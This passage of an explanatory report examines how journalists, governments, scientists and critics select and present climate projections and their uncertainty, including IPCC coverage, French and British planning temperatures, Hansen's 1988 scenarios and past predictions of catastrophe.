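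Other coverage, including a second Guardian article and one by Ars Technica, stayed close to the paper. *Science* ended its report with Gavin Schmidt's comment that the study was one piece of information, which pushed the likely sensitivity back towards 3°C. The IPCC's best estimate is now 3°C, and the top of its likely range is 4°C. Journalists who asked an outside scientist got a better guide to the eventual assessment than those who relied on the release.

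### What most coverage contains

Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong, so they can't show what climate coverage is usually like. Content analyses, in which researchers collect articles by a fixed rule and count how many have a particular feature, give a better idea.

*Climate change in the media* (Painter, 2013) examined about 350 articles from three newspapers in each of six countries: Australia, France, India, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 80% of the articles contained what Painter called a disaster frame, and in 44% it appeared in the headline or the first few lines. Nearly 80% contained some uncertainty, but usually less prominently. Of the articles about IPCC reports, only 15% explained what the likelihood or confidence terms meant.

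Painter also calls the disaster frame "implicit risk", and it covers possible harm in a broad sense. An accurate article about an IPCC report on floods and crop losses would probably qualify, so the 80% does not measure exaggeration.

In *How certain is ‘certain’?*, Collins and Nerlich looked at how the English-language press handled calibrated language in the IPCC's 2013 report. They collected 1,906 news items from two weeks around its publication. Only 272, or 14%, conveyed that words such as "extremely likely" belonged to a fixed scale. That count is generous because it includes articles that merely noted a rise in certainty from 90% to 95%. Only 47 articles stated the definition explicitly, and 17 of those were duplicates.

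The 14% makes the press look somewhat worse than it was, because it includes items that did not discuss the report's certainty at all. Among the 923 of 1,906 items that did, the share was 29%. Journalists put "extremely likely" in quotation marks in 83% of the cases where it appeared. This signalled that the wording was not their own, but it did not tell readers that the phrase means a probability of at least 95%.

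Some of the people who did discuss the percentage misunderstood it. The IPCC was 95% certain that humans were the main cause of recent warming, and a Telegraph reader asked whether this meant 19 out of 20 scientists agreed. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, made the same mistake in a joke, comparing the remaining 5% to the share of people who think Elvis is still alive.

### Few doomsday narratives in 2021 and 2022

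Painter and colleagues studied 252 articles about the three volumes of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. The articles came from the five most popular news sites in each of Britain and the United States, five sites in India, English-language media across Africa, and the Reuters news agency. Only 18 articles, or 7%, explained how scientists calculate scenarios, some in a single sentence.

Painter and colleagues also looked for hard deadlines, which they defined as a year or a number of years combined with language such as "catastrophe" or "climate disaster". After the 12-year headlines of 2018, they had expected to find many, but only 15 articles, or 6%, used one without rejecting it. Others raised the idea to dispute it, including a BBC article in which the IPCC author Amanda Maycock explained that 1.5°C is "not a cliff edge".

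This result is evidence against the claim that the media turn every climate finding into an alarm. So is the fact that 55% of the articles about the volume on physical science included the idea of several possible futures. Climate sceptics' usual complaints about the scenarios were also absent. Journalists mostly failed to explain the projections, rather than exaggerating them.

A milder kind of urgency was more common. Across the three volumes, 70 articles, or 28%, presented the future as a choice between two outcomes, with phrases such as "now or never" or a "closing window". Both phrases came from the IPCC. Jim Skea, who led the volume on cutting emissions, used "now or never" in its press release, and "closing window" appeared in the summary of the volume on impacts.

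The study covered only the two or three days after each launch, when journalists had new IPCC documents to work from and specialist reporters were probably paying attention. Opinion columns and campaign coverage in an ordinary month may be different. Painter and colleagues recorded whether something was present, not how prominent it was, so a deadline in a headline counted the same as one in the last paragraph. They tested the agreement between their two coders on only six articles, and all three researchers had worked for the IPCC. They did not apply the same method to the earlier coverage, so the result is not evidence that doomsday narratives declined after 2018.

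### Press releases or journalists?

None of these content analyses compared each article with the press release and scientific text it was based on, which would be the best way to find out who removes the caveats. But they contain some useful comparisons.

The main text of the IPCC's 2021 press release on physical science did not mention scenarios, although the summary for policymakers used the word 115 times. More than half of the articles still conveyed that there was a range of scenarios, so many journalists had restored something the press release left out. In 2013, by contrast, the IPCC's press release explained its likelihood terms, though only in the closing paragraph, and few journalists passed the explanation on.

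The summary of the 2022 volume on cutting emissions stated that its projections "are neither predictions nor forecasts", and only 2% of articles about that volume used either word for the scenarios. The figures were 24% and 18% for the other two volumes, whose summaries had no such statement. Painter and colleagues think the statement may partly explain the difference. But articles about the emissions volume also discussed scenarios less often, so their writers had fewer chances to use the wrong word.

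Alarming language often comes from scientists too. In Painter's six-country study, 70% of the articles about IPCC reports quoted scientists or scientific documents expressing some version of the disaster frame. This and the Sherwood case make it hard to blame journalists alone. But journalists choose which quotations to use, so the figures don't show how much each group contributes.

### Why newsrooms leave uncertainty out

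Garro, Wisbar and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, asked journalists directly. They held a one-day workshop in Hamburg with 11 data journalists from seven newsrooms, six in Germany and one in Switzerland. The participants described several reasons for leaving uncertainty out of a graphic:

- Time: a graphic that shows uncertainty needs more data processing, design work and explanation, so it is more likely to appear in a large project than in daily news.
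- Space: a full page in print can hold details that don't fit on a phone screen or in a social media post.
- Missing data: the source may not provide a range, or journalists may not know which measure of uncertainty to use.
- Readers' reactions: people may misread the graphic, give up on it, or take uncertainty as a sign that the information is unreliable.
- A clear message: a range can obscure the point that the editors want to make.

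As an example of the last problem, one participant described their team's election graphic, which showed one German party ahead of another. The journalists wanted readers to see who was leading, so they chose not to emphasise that the two parties' ranges overlapped. A climate editor faces a similar choice when the ranges for adjacent emissions scenarios overlap.

The journalists often made these decisions by intuition. They had little evidence about what readers understood and relied on indirect signs such as clicks, comments and how many people finished an article. But a misleading headline can also get many clicks.

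The workshop was small, and its main examples were election polls, hurricane paths and war maps, not climate projections. Garro and colleagues also recruited people already experienced in showing uncertainty. Journalists without that experience, working on a launch-day story, may well leave out more.

The participants preferred simple solutions to elaborate graphics, such as a short explanation in plain language and a basic version that interested readers could expand. For polls, one suggested printing the average first and the range after it in brackets. The IPCC's summary had used almost exactly this format for the emissions cut by 2030, but its own press release left out the bracketed range.

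## Why officials, campaigners and opponents choose the numbers they quote

A newsroom may drop a range for lack of time and space, but that doesn't explain why a minister, a campaigner or a critic picks one end of it. Some of these people have explained their reasons in writing. More often, others infer the reason from the number and who benefits from it. That is weaker evidence, since someone may quote a high or low figure because they believe it.

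### Planning for a single temperature

The best-documented reason for choosing a particular number is to get organisations that depend on each other to prepare for the same amount of warming. If a railway prepares for 4°C and its electricity supplier prepares for only 2°C, a heatwave may still stop the trains by cutting off their power.

In 2023, the French Ministry for Ecological Transition proposed a common "reference warming path" in a consultation paper, *La trajectoire de réchauffement de référence pour l'adaptation au changement climatique*. On this path, the world warms by 1.5°C by 2030, 2°C by 2050 and 3°C by 2100, compared with pre-industrial times. Land warms faster than the ocean, so the equivalent figures for mainland France are about 2°C, 2.7°C and 4°C. The ministry preferred warming levels to emissions scenarios partly because the IPCC doesn't assign probabilities to scenarios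 and replaces them every few years, so studies that use them soon become dated. It also thought warming levels were much easier to explain.

The French Ministry for Ecological Transition called its path to 3°C of global warming "pessimistic", in contrast to an "optimistic" one that stops at 1.5°C. But it had placed the 3°C between two IPCC medians, 2.8°C if governments kept their pledges and 3.2°C under the policies in force at the end of 2020. In January 2026 the government wrote the path into France's environment code. The ministry's press kit, *La trajectoire de réchauffement de référence pour l'adaptation au changement climatique* (2026), described it as the "trend" scenario. A month later, the ministry's *Plan national d'adaptation au changement climatique* (2026) called it the "expected" warming, though the figures had stayed the same throughout.

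"Trend" is the fairest of the three labels. Under the 2026 medium scenario, which has a median of 2.9°C, the chance of exceeding 3°C in 2100 is about 42%. By the planner's formula, 3°C is the right level to plan for if preparing for too little warming costs only about 1.4 times as much as preparing for too much. That ratio is low for a dam or a power station, and the 2023 paper suggested that critical infrastructure might need a higher level.

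Denis Fégné, a Socialist member of parliament, objected that the state's environmental inspectorate had recommended at least two scenarios. In its reply of July 2026, printed with his question in *Portée juridique et utilité opérationnelle de la TRACC*, the government called the path a shared compass but did not explain why there was only one. Planners still get a range for local effects, such as the number of nights that stay above 20°C. *French adaptation trajectory*, a presentation by Drouin (2026), shows that the official data give the minimum, median and maximum of the model ensemble at each warming level.

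Some of the coverage confused warming in France with global warming. The headline of The Connexion's *‘Face the reality’* said France was preparing for "+4C global warming", although the article quoted an official who gave 3°C for the world and 4°C for France. Euronews' *‘Adapting is not giving up’* (2025) also described 4°C as global heating, and added that scientists predicted "at least 4C" in France. Four degrees is a fairly central figure for France but a remote one for the world, with about a 3% chance by 2100 under the medium scenario. This confusion could arise without any motive to exaggerate. AFP's *France prepares for dramatic warming scenario; UK urged to set 'ambitious' targets* (2024) got the geography right but reported that mainland France was "on track" for four degrees, which made a planning assumption sound like a forecast.

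### Britain's "minimum" of 2°C

In August 2025 the British environment minister Emma Hardy asked the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, for a "minimum climate scenario" to use as a common planning assumption and a basis for stronger adaptation objectives (Hardy, 2025, *Letter from Emma Hardy MP to Baroness Brown*). The committee replied on 15 October that the country should prepare, at a minimum, for the weather extremes that 2°C of global warming would bring by 2050 (Climate Change Committee, 2025). It added that 4°C by 2100 "cannot yet be ruled out" and that planners should consider it.

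The committee chose 2050 because many serious risks will have arrived by then and because projects such as reservoirs take decades. It explained that conditions at later dates depend too much on future emissions, and that those dates are so distant that they "struggle to motivate effective action today". The committee's own explanation shows that a planning date can also be chosen partly to persuade.

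The "minimum" of 2°C is the least warming that Britain should prepare for, but it is easy to misread as the least that will occur. The committee's central estimate was that the world would reach about 2°C in the 2050s and 2.5°C to 3°C by 2100, so there is a roughly even chance that warming in 2050 will be below 2°C. If the climate responds more strongly than expected, warming could reach about 2.5°C by the 2050s and 3.5°C by 2100. Exceeding 4°C would require both a high-end climate response and emissions at the upper end of current-policy estimates.

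| | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Planning level for 2050 | 2°C globally, 2.7°C in mainland France | at least 2°C globally |
| Planning level for 2100 | 3°C globally, 4°C in mainland France | none, but planners should consider 4°C globally |
| Central estimates for 2100 in the official documents | 2.8°C and 3.2°C globally | 2.5°C to 3°C globally |

The BBC's *Government told to prepare for 2C warming by 2050* reported that Britain should be ready for "at least 2C of global warming by 2050". It left out the 4°C figure and the central estimate for 2100, and mistakenly described the proposed objectives as a way to prevent further warming. NDTV's *Britain Is Ill-Prepared For Extreme Weather, Warn Climate Advisers* kept the 4°C figure and the words "cannot be ruled out". An adaptationuk (2025) newsletter in *Climate Adaptation UK* summarised the advice as "we should be planning to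 adapt for 4°C of warming", but then quoted the committee's actual wording.

The UK government adopted the 2°C minimum in July 2026. In its post *Building a more resilient UK* (2026), the environment ministry, Defra, gives the same reason as the French, which is that every sector should plan for the same kinds of impacts.

### Fear of blame

Another explanation is that officials quote high figures because the public punishes a missed disaster more than a false alarm. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances they had given before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed more than 300 people. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. But false alarms can end careers too. David Sencer lost his job as head of the US Centers for Disease Control after a campaign in 1976 to vaccinate Americans against a swine flu epidemic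 that never came.

Research on voters doesn't clearly support the explanation either. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. An official who thinks only of the next election may therefore gain little from a warning that leads to early preparation.

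Fear of blame is a more plausible reason to overstate tomorrow's storm than the warming of 2100, when today's ministers will no longer be in office. Neither the French nor the British planning documents mention this fear, so its influence on long-range projections remains an inference. Naming any figure also carries a political risk. In *La politique d'adaptation au changement climatique de la France*, the think tank Terra Nova calls it a bet on the future and suggests that this is probably why few countries publish a clear reference path.

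### The double ethical bind

The most quoted evidence that scientists exaggerate to persuade is Stephen Schneider's 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. Schneider said that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disaster, and that they need public support and media coverage to do so. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he continued, and to make "simplified, dramatic statements" with little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to decide on a balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

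The economist Julian Simon used the interview against Schneider in an article in *Resources and Population* (Simon, 1996). He ended the quotation just before its last sentence. As first printed, the article also quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", which he had never said. Simon told the editor about that mistake, but too late for the printed issue. In his reply, Schneider explained that he had been criticising a media system that gives nobody time for both the caveats and the dangers. He rejected exaggeration and recommended that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and back up their short statements with detailed articles and books.

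Schneider (1988) had described the same bind in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, a year before the interview, and had also advised looking for better metaphors. That makes it less likely that his clarification, written seven years later in the middle of a quarrel, was self-serving. His own metaphor was a set of dice on which the greenhouse effect replaces some cold faces with warm ones, so no single hot summer proves the dice are loaded. He also worried that scientists would lose credibility if the next summer turned out cold.

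In the interview, Schneider describes feeling pressure to drop caveats. Critics had some reason to read "we have to" as advice, but the passage isn't evidence that he or other scientists gave in to the pressure. There is even less evidence about editors. An opinion article on Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, suggests that editors may pick "the scariest number in a range" to get clicks, but offers no evidence for it.

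### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, reviewed comparisons of projections with later observations and concluded that scientists had underestimated important changes more often than they had overestimated them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who breaks those norms with a dramatic claim risks losing colleagues' respect, even if the claim proves correct. One of their cases was the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose possible rapid loss the IPCC left out of its 2007 sea-level range.

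The evidence from Brysse's group doesn't fully support its explanation that scientists underestimate climate change out of caution. Underestimates can also come from poor data or a missing process, as with the ice sheets in the 2007 projections. Whether scientists appear to have underestimated a change also depends on which projections are compared. The group acknowledged that scientists had overestimated some changes.

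*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,191 uses of calibrated language in the IPCC's 2013 volume on physical science. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the probability terms were only "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "virtually certain", made up no more than 8% in any part of the volume.

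The researchers offer three explanations. First, the IPCC's guidance encourages authors to report uncertain findings and unlikely outcomes, and lets them state the best-established facts without a rating. Second, the climate is complicated, and a single well-measured change may have several uncertain causes. Third, hostile scrutiny may make scientists more cautious, an effect the researchers call "seepage". They note that organisations opposed to climate policy cite the IPCC's weaker ratings selectively as evidence that the science is unreliable.

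The first two explanations mean that the count alone can't show understatement. If the most certain findings carry no rating, the remaining ratings will look cautious even when every one is accurate. Seepage is an inferred motive, and Herrando-Pérez and colleagues write only that it "seems perhaps" the main one. But the IPCC has reason to fear mistakes. Its 2007 report gave 2035 as the date by which the Himalayan glaciers would disappear, which was centuries too early, and critics used the error against the whole organisation.

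Scientists can understate a danger while public figures overstate it, because the two groups answer to different audiences. Colleagues and critics are quick to punish a scientist who overstates, while a campaigner who includes every caveat may get no coverage. Scientific caution can also give campaigners and their opponents more extreme numbers to quote. If scientists report a 90% range instead of a 66% range to avoid sounding too sure, the range for the May 2026 distribution widens from 2.4°C–3.3°C to 2.1°C–3.7°C. The median is still 2.8°C, but a campaigner can now write "up to 3.7°C" and an opponent "as little as 2.1°C".

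### How opponents select

Opponents of climate policy can quote the lowest figure. They can also treat the highest as the official forecast and refute it, as the climatologist Patrick Michaels did in 1998 when he showed the US Congress only the highest of James Hansen's three scenarios.

*A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* was published by the US Department of Energy in July 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for disputing mainstream assessments. They pointed out that climate sensitivity in the models ranges from 1.8°C to 5.7°C, and favoured lower estimates drawn from historical data. They also argued that oversensitive models and implausible emissions scenarios had together exaggerated future warming.

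The critics had a point about the hot models and about SSP5-8.5, which the scenario designers abandoned nine months later. But the IPCC had already corrected its warming projections for the hot models, and estimates for current policies don't use the highest scenario. The criticism is strongest against studies that combined uncorrected model results with RCP8.5 and called the outcome business as usual. It is much weaker against the central projections.

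More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied to the department's report in September 2025 with a review of over 400 pages. They accused its five authors of citing research selectively and misrepresenting it. The same month, the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had grown stronger since 2009, when the Environmental Protection Agency found that these gases endanger the public. The agency had proposed to withdraw that finding, the legal basis for regulating the gases, when the department's report came out, and cited the report in its proposal. The report's political use is therefore documented, but it is an inference that its authors chose their figures for that purpose, since all five had held similar views for years.

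President Trump more plainly treated the highest scenario as the forecast when he responded to the new scenarios in 2026. According to Common Dreams, his post claimed that climate scientists had admitted being wrong, and the New York Post and the Daily Caller presented the change as an IPCC scandal, although the IPCC had not designed the scenarios. The opinion article describes RCP8.5 as "always meant as an unlikely outlier". But opponents who took it for the official forecast were repeating the mistake of some scientists, who had called it business as usual.

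### What negotiators did with the models

All these explanations assume that people know the full distribution and choose a number from it, but they may instead have formed a view earlier and kept it. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) tested this on more than 200 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate talks, many of them negotiators. They asked participants to estimate warming by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' results in one of three randomly assigned formats, and then asked them to estimate again.

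The policymakers moved their estimates towards the models but gave more weight to their own earlier views. Those who saw the individual models' results as well as the statistical range moved further. Business students who took the same test started from similar estimates but moved closer to the models than the policymakers did, and seeing the individual results made no difference to them. Results from students may therefore be a poor guide to how officials will react to a graph.

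Someone who already knows the subject well can reasonably hold on to an earlier view. The experiment measured what policymakers believed, not what they would say in public, so it can't show how often they quote a number they don't believe. But it does make sincere disagreement a plausible explanation for the numbers they choose, as an alternative to a hidden motive.

### When an extreme is legitimate

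Quoting an extreme is easiest to justify when a decision depends on it. The IPCC asks its authors to report unlikely outcomes for this reason, since some would do great damage. The Climate Change Committee usefully distinguished the 2°C that Britain should at least prepare for from the 4°C that planners should consider. If the chance of 4°C is 3%, as in the medium scenario, designing something for 4°C pays only when each degree of under-preparation costs about 30 times as much as a degree of over-preparation. Few houses would meet that test, though a nuclear site might. Checking on paper how a plan would fail at 4°C costs far less and makes sense for many more projects.

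An opponent of an expensive scheme can fairly ask whether it would still be worthwhile if the world warmed by only 2.2°C, the 5th percentile of the medium scenario. But presenting 2.2°C as the likely outcome would be as misleading as presenting 3.9°C, the 95th percentile, as likely.

Persuasion is the harder case, because a campaigner may honestly believe that a small chance of catastrophe should decide the matter. In his reply to Simon, Schneider wrote that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, but what to do about it is a choice of values. A campaigner who gives the odds of 4°C along with the figure lets listeners make that choice themselves. The French consultation paper openly put that choice to the public by asking what level of protection people wanted. Calling the resulting 4°C the "expected" warming hides the fact that someone had to choose it.

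## How past projections and quoted extremes compare with what happened

Nobody can check a figure for 2100 yet, but scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and the oldest can now be compared with decades of measurements. A projection can miss because emissions differed from those it assumed, or because the climate responded more or less strongly to them than the model predicted, and only the second is an error in the model.

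### Scoring the warming and the response

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated these errors by scoring each projection in two ways. They compared the projected temperature trend with the observed one, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection. They also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

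implied response = 3.7 × warming / change in human-caused forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is an estimate of the transient climate response. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, and the world warmed by 0.6°C from 1 watt. The projected warming was 50% too high because the assumed forcing was wrong, but the model's physics was right, since the implied response is 2.2°C in both cases.

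Of the 17 projections the team scored, 14 came from papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three came from the IPCC's first three reports. The team counted a projection as matching the observations if the 95% interval for the difference between them included zero.

| Comparison | Matched | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

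Five projections matched only after the adjustment, and one, made by J. M. Mitchell in 1970, stopped matching. It had projected the right warming because two errors cancelled out. Like several models of that decade, Mitchell's ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made it respond too strongly, and it counted only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low.

The count of 14 out of 17 slightly overstates how accurate the projections were, because a short record has a wide margin of error and is easy to match. Hausfather and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect projection and 0 for one no better than assuming no warming. The average score was 0.69 on both measures, so adjusting for forcing produced more matches but did not raise the average skill. On the other hand, the 17 include three scenarios from a single 1988 paper, which could not all have matched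 the observed warming because they assumed different futures.

The economist Ross McKitrick, who later co-wrote the US Department of Energy's report, points out that a projection's forcing comes from a submodel that converts emissions into concentrations and concentrations into forcing (McKitrick 2020). Adjusting for errors in forcing therefore removes scientific mistakes about the carbon cycle from the score, as well as wrong guesses about human behaviour. The adjusted score is the right test of how a model responds to forcing, but a planner who relied on the projected temperature needs the unadjusted score.

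### Hansen's three scenarios

The best-known of the 17 came from the NASA scientist James Hansen, who presented them to a US Senate committee in June 1988. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* (2017), a page updated every year, gives their trends alongside the observed trend. The skill scores are from Hausfather's team and cover 1988 to 2017.

| Scenario | Assumed forcing | Trend since 1984, °C a decade | Skill, warming over time | Skill, per unit of forcing |
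|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | exponential growth | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | roughly linear growth | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | almost constant after 2000 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Observed | | 0.23 | | |

Hansen and his co-authors called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". They wrote that A must eventually be "on the high side of reality", and that C required deeper emissions cuts than most people had imagined.

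Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes the CFCs governments had agreed to limit under the Montreal Protocol. Adjusting for that difference (1.54 ÷ 1.27) leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the margin of error. The model was probably also too sensitive. Its climate sensitivity was 4.2°C, well above the IPCC's current estimate of 3°C, and RealClimate estimated in 2018 that 3.6°C would have fitted better.

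Critics preferred to compare the observations with scenario C. *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, noted that C had the most accurate trend even though it held carbon dioxide at 368 parts per million after 2000, while the real concentration rose to 407 by 2017. That is a fair objection to the model's sensitivity, but it doesn't make C a good projection, because the scenario produced a similar amount of warming from much less forcing. C's trend is also no longer the closest, since with data up to 2025 the observed trend is 0.06°C a decade below B's and 0.08°C a decade above C's.

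### The testimony that showed only scenario A

In July 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels told the US Congress that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997. Surface thermometers showed 0.11°C. In written testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he called the forecast "an astounding failure". The 0.45°C figure came from scenario A, and Michaels did not mention scenarios B or C.

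The comparison would have been weak even with all three lines. At its long-term rate, scenario A warms by only about 0.3°C in nine years, B by 0.26°C and C by 0.14°C. Natural variability can move a single year by about 0.25°C in either direction, so comparing two individual years could not show which scenario was right. The 0.45°C probably also included some of the model's random variation.

Michaels later defended his choice by saying that Hansen had called scenario A "business as usual". Skeptical Science's *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 1* acknowledges that Hansen used those words in his 1988 testimony. Hansen replied that his testimony rested on B. He had shown Congress a graph with all three scenarios, and every map of future temperatures used B. The label justified including A, but not omitting B and C. Actual emissions between 1988 and 1998 were closest to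 C, according to dana1981 (2012) in *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 2*. Steve McIntyre, a critic of mainstream climate research, wrote in Climate Audit's *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988* that Michaels should have shown B and C.

Michaels also knew that the scenario might be at fault, because he argued in the same testimony that methane and carbon dioxide were increasing more slowly than expected. If so, scenario A's conditions had not been met, and its high temperature was no evidence against the model. But an audience that saw only one line could not tell whether the scenario or the model was wrong. The novelist Michael Crichton later wrote that Hansen had been wrong by 300%, which is about how far 0.45°C exceeds 0.11°C. Hansen traced Crichton's claim to Michaels's version of the graph.

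Michaels gave Congress his own figure of about 1°C of warming over the next century. That is roughly 0.1°C a decade, less than half the observed rate since 1984. His figure was conditional too, because he assumed greenhouse gases would keep growing slowly.

### The slowdown of 1998–2012

From about 1998 to 2012, the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than the average of the models. Some people concluded that global warming had paused, or that the models had failed.

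The central line of a temperature projection is smooth because it averages many model runs. The real climate behaves like a single run, which can go a decade without warming, so anyone who expected temperatures to follow the line was bound to be surprised at some point.

Starting from 1998 made the slowdown look more dramatic. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that releases heat from the ocean, had made that year exceptionally hot. Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026), in *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*, estimate that a year as hot as 1998 had only about a 2.5% chance of occurring at the time, even with human-caused warming.

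Suppose the world warms by exactly 0.2°C a decade, except that the first year of a 15-year record is 0.2°C hotter than that trend. Someone who compares only the first and last years will find 0.08°C of warming instead of 0.28°C. The slope of a trend line fitted to all 15 years falls much less, from 0.2°C to 0.15°C a decade.

One hot year therefore can't explain the whole slowdown. Hausfather reviewed the episode in December 2025 in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Part of the slowdown appeared because scientists had not fully allowed for the switch from ships to buoys in measuring sea temperature. Natural variability also played an important part, and its effect largely disappeared in later years.

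### Record heat since 2023

Between 2011 and 2025 the world warmed by about 0.4°C a decade, and Skeptical Science shows that this trend is further above the CMIP5 models' average than the earlier slowdown was below it. The recent trend may be just as misleading as the slowdown, because the period began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and had an El Niño near its end. Hausfather thinks natural variability probably contributed to the trend, and he puts human-caused warming at about 0.27°C a decade.

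Over longer periods, the older models have done well:

| Model generation | When run | Average warming since 1970, compared with observations | Average passes 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | about 2004 | about the same | around 2030 |
| CMIP5 | about 2011 | about 10% faster | around 2030 |
| CMIP6, all models | about 2020 | about 23% faster | around 2025 |
| CMIP6 without the hot models | about 2020 | about the same | around 2030 |

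Much of this agreement covers years that had already passed when the modellers ran the models. The projected date for passing 1.5°C is a better test. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years, close to the date from the two older generations of models.

How well recent warming matches projections depends on which projections are used. Hausfather's January review, *State of the climate* (2026), put 2025 at 1.44°C, almost exactly the average of all the CMIP6 models under SSP2-4.5, including the hot models. The years 2023 to 2025 were above the IPCC's central estimate, which is lower than that average, but generally within its assessed range. However, observed warming over the past 18 years has been faster than in 95% of the CMIP5 models.

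Estimates of how unusual the heat was differ widely. Mann and colleagues averaged 44 models, scaled the result to fit temperatures from 1880 to 2022, and added random natural variation to create 40,000 alternative histories. In about 12% of them, 2024 was hotter than it actually was. Berkeley Earth, a research group that compiles temperature records, put the chance of the heat of 2023–25 at less than one in 100. In an earlier study, Terhaar and colleagues described the jump in sea surface temperature in 2023–24 as a one-in-512-year event.

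These figures measure different things. Mann's team looked at how often a single year would be that hot, and Terhaar's looked at the size of a jump. Berkeley Earth considered only greenhouse gases and natural variability, and concluded that something else had probably added to the warming. One candidate is the fall in sulphur pollution, which had been cooling the planet. The models' scenarios also include this fall. The 12% isn't evidence that the models have the right sensitivity, because Mann's team had already scaled the models to fit the record.

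The forecasts for 2026 are the next to be tested. In *State of the climate*, a November update, Hausfather (2026) estimated that 2026 would reach about 1.52°C and had a 67% chance of being the hottest year on record, based on the average of six datasets. Three days later, *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that the EU's Copernicus service put the chance of equalling or beating the record at 20%. Both headlines could be right, because Copernicus uses its own dataset.

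Hausfather expects 2027 to reach about 1.7°C of warming because of a record El Niño. If human-caused warming is then about 1.42°C, 2027 would be roughly 0.28°C above the long-term trend, slightly more than natural variability usually adds. One such year would be weak evidence against the projections, but several would be hard to explain as natural variability.

Some researchers already think the models' scores need revising. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, found that natural variability had held down measured warming in recent decades, so scientists who compared models with those decades would have judged sensitive models too harshly. Gyuleva's team also used satellite measurements of the planet's energy imbalance, and estimated the transient climate response at 2.25°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8°C. If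 they are right, some projections that seemed to match the observations up to 2017 were too cool.

Aris (2026) treated this as settled in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* and raised a 2.6°C estimate for 2100 to 3.25°C. That calculation also adds 25% to warming that has already happened. Applying the increase only to future warming would give about 2.9°C. Gyuleva told Aris that the results needed confirmation from other evidence, and the climate scientist Drew Shindell doubted that the satellite trends were a good test of models.

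However, the energy imbalance is now almost double what climate models predicted, according to Eos, an Earth science magazine. A model can therefore get surface temperature about right while underestimating how fast the whole planet is gaining heat.

### Predictions of catastrophe

Quoted extremes have a much worse record. Rode and Fischbeck reviewed predictions of climate catastrophe in *Apocalypse now* (2021). *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) reports that they found 79 predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, and that all 48 whose dates had passed by the end of 2020 were wrong. Fischbeck also objected that so many of the predictions were given without any uncertainty about the date.

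Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters did, but predictions that mentioned it had a smaller presence online, so people searching the web are more likely to find the overconfident ones. This doesn't prove that caveats reduce attention, since the predictions also differed in who made them and what they were about.

The counts of 0 out of 48 and 14 out of 17 don't show that climate models are reliable and warnings worthless, because the two studies selected forecasts differently. Hausfather's team searched for papers that gave future temperatures and carbon dioxide concentrations, whether or not they turned out to be right. Rode and Fischbeck looked for predictions of catastrophe, and a list of those can hardly contain successes. As Rode told Labroots (2021), truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure", because nobody would be left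 to record a success. People could record a correct forecast of a lesser disaster, but it may no longer look extreme and so be left off such a list.

The failures also count more heavily against some claims than others. Suppose each of the 48 predictions had been an outer limit with a 2.5% chance of coming true, like the date of 2025 for the Atlantic circulation. If the predictions were independent, the chance of all 48 failing would be 30%, so the record would be unremarkable. If each had a 10% chance of coming true, that figure would fall to 0.6%. If a prediction was made with certainty, one failure is enough to show that the certainty was unjustified. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell whether a failed date was a bad forecast or a remote possibility that didn't happen.

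Deadlines for action, such as the "12 years" of 2018, don't predict an event by a certain date, unlike Al Gore's forecast of an ice-free Arctic summer. Anyone who counts these deadlines as failed predictions has misread them.

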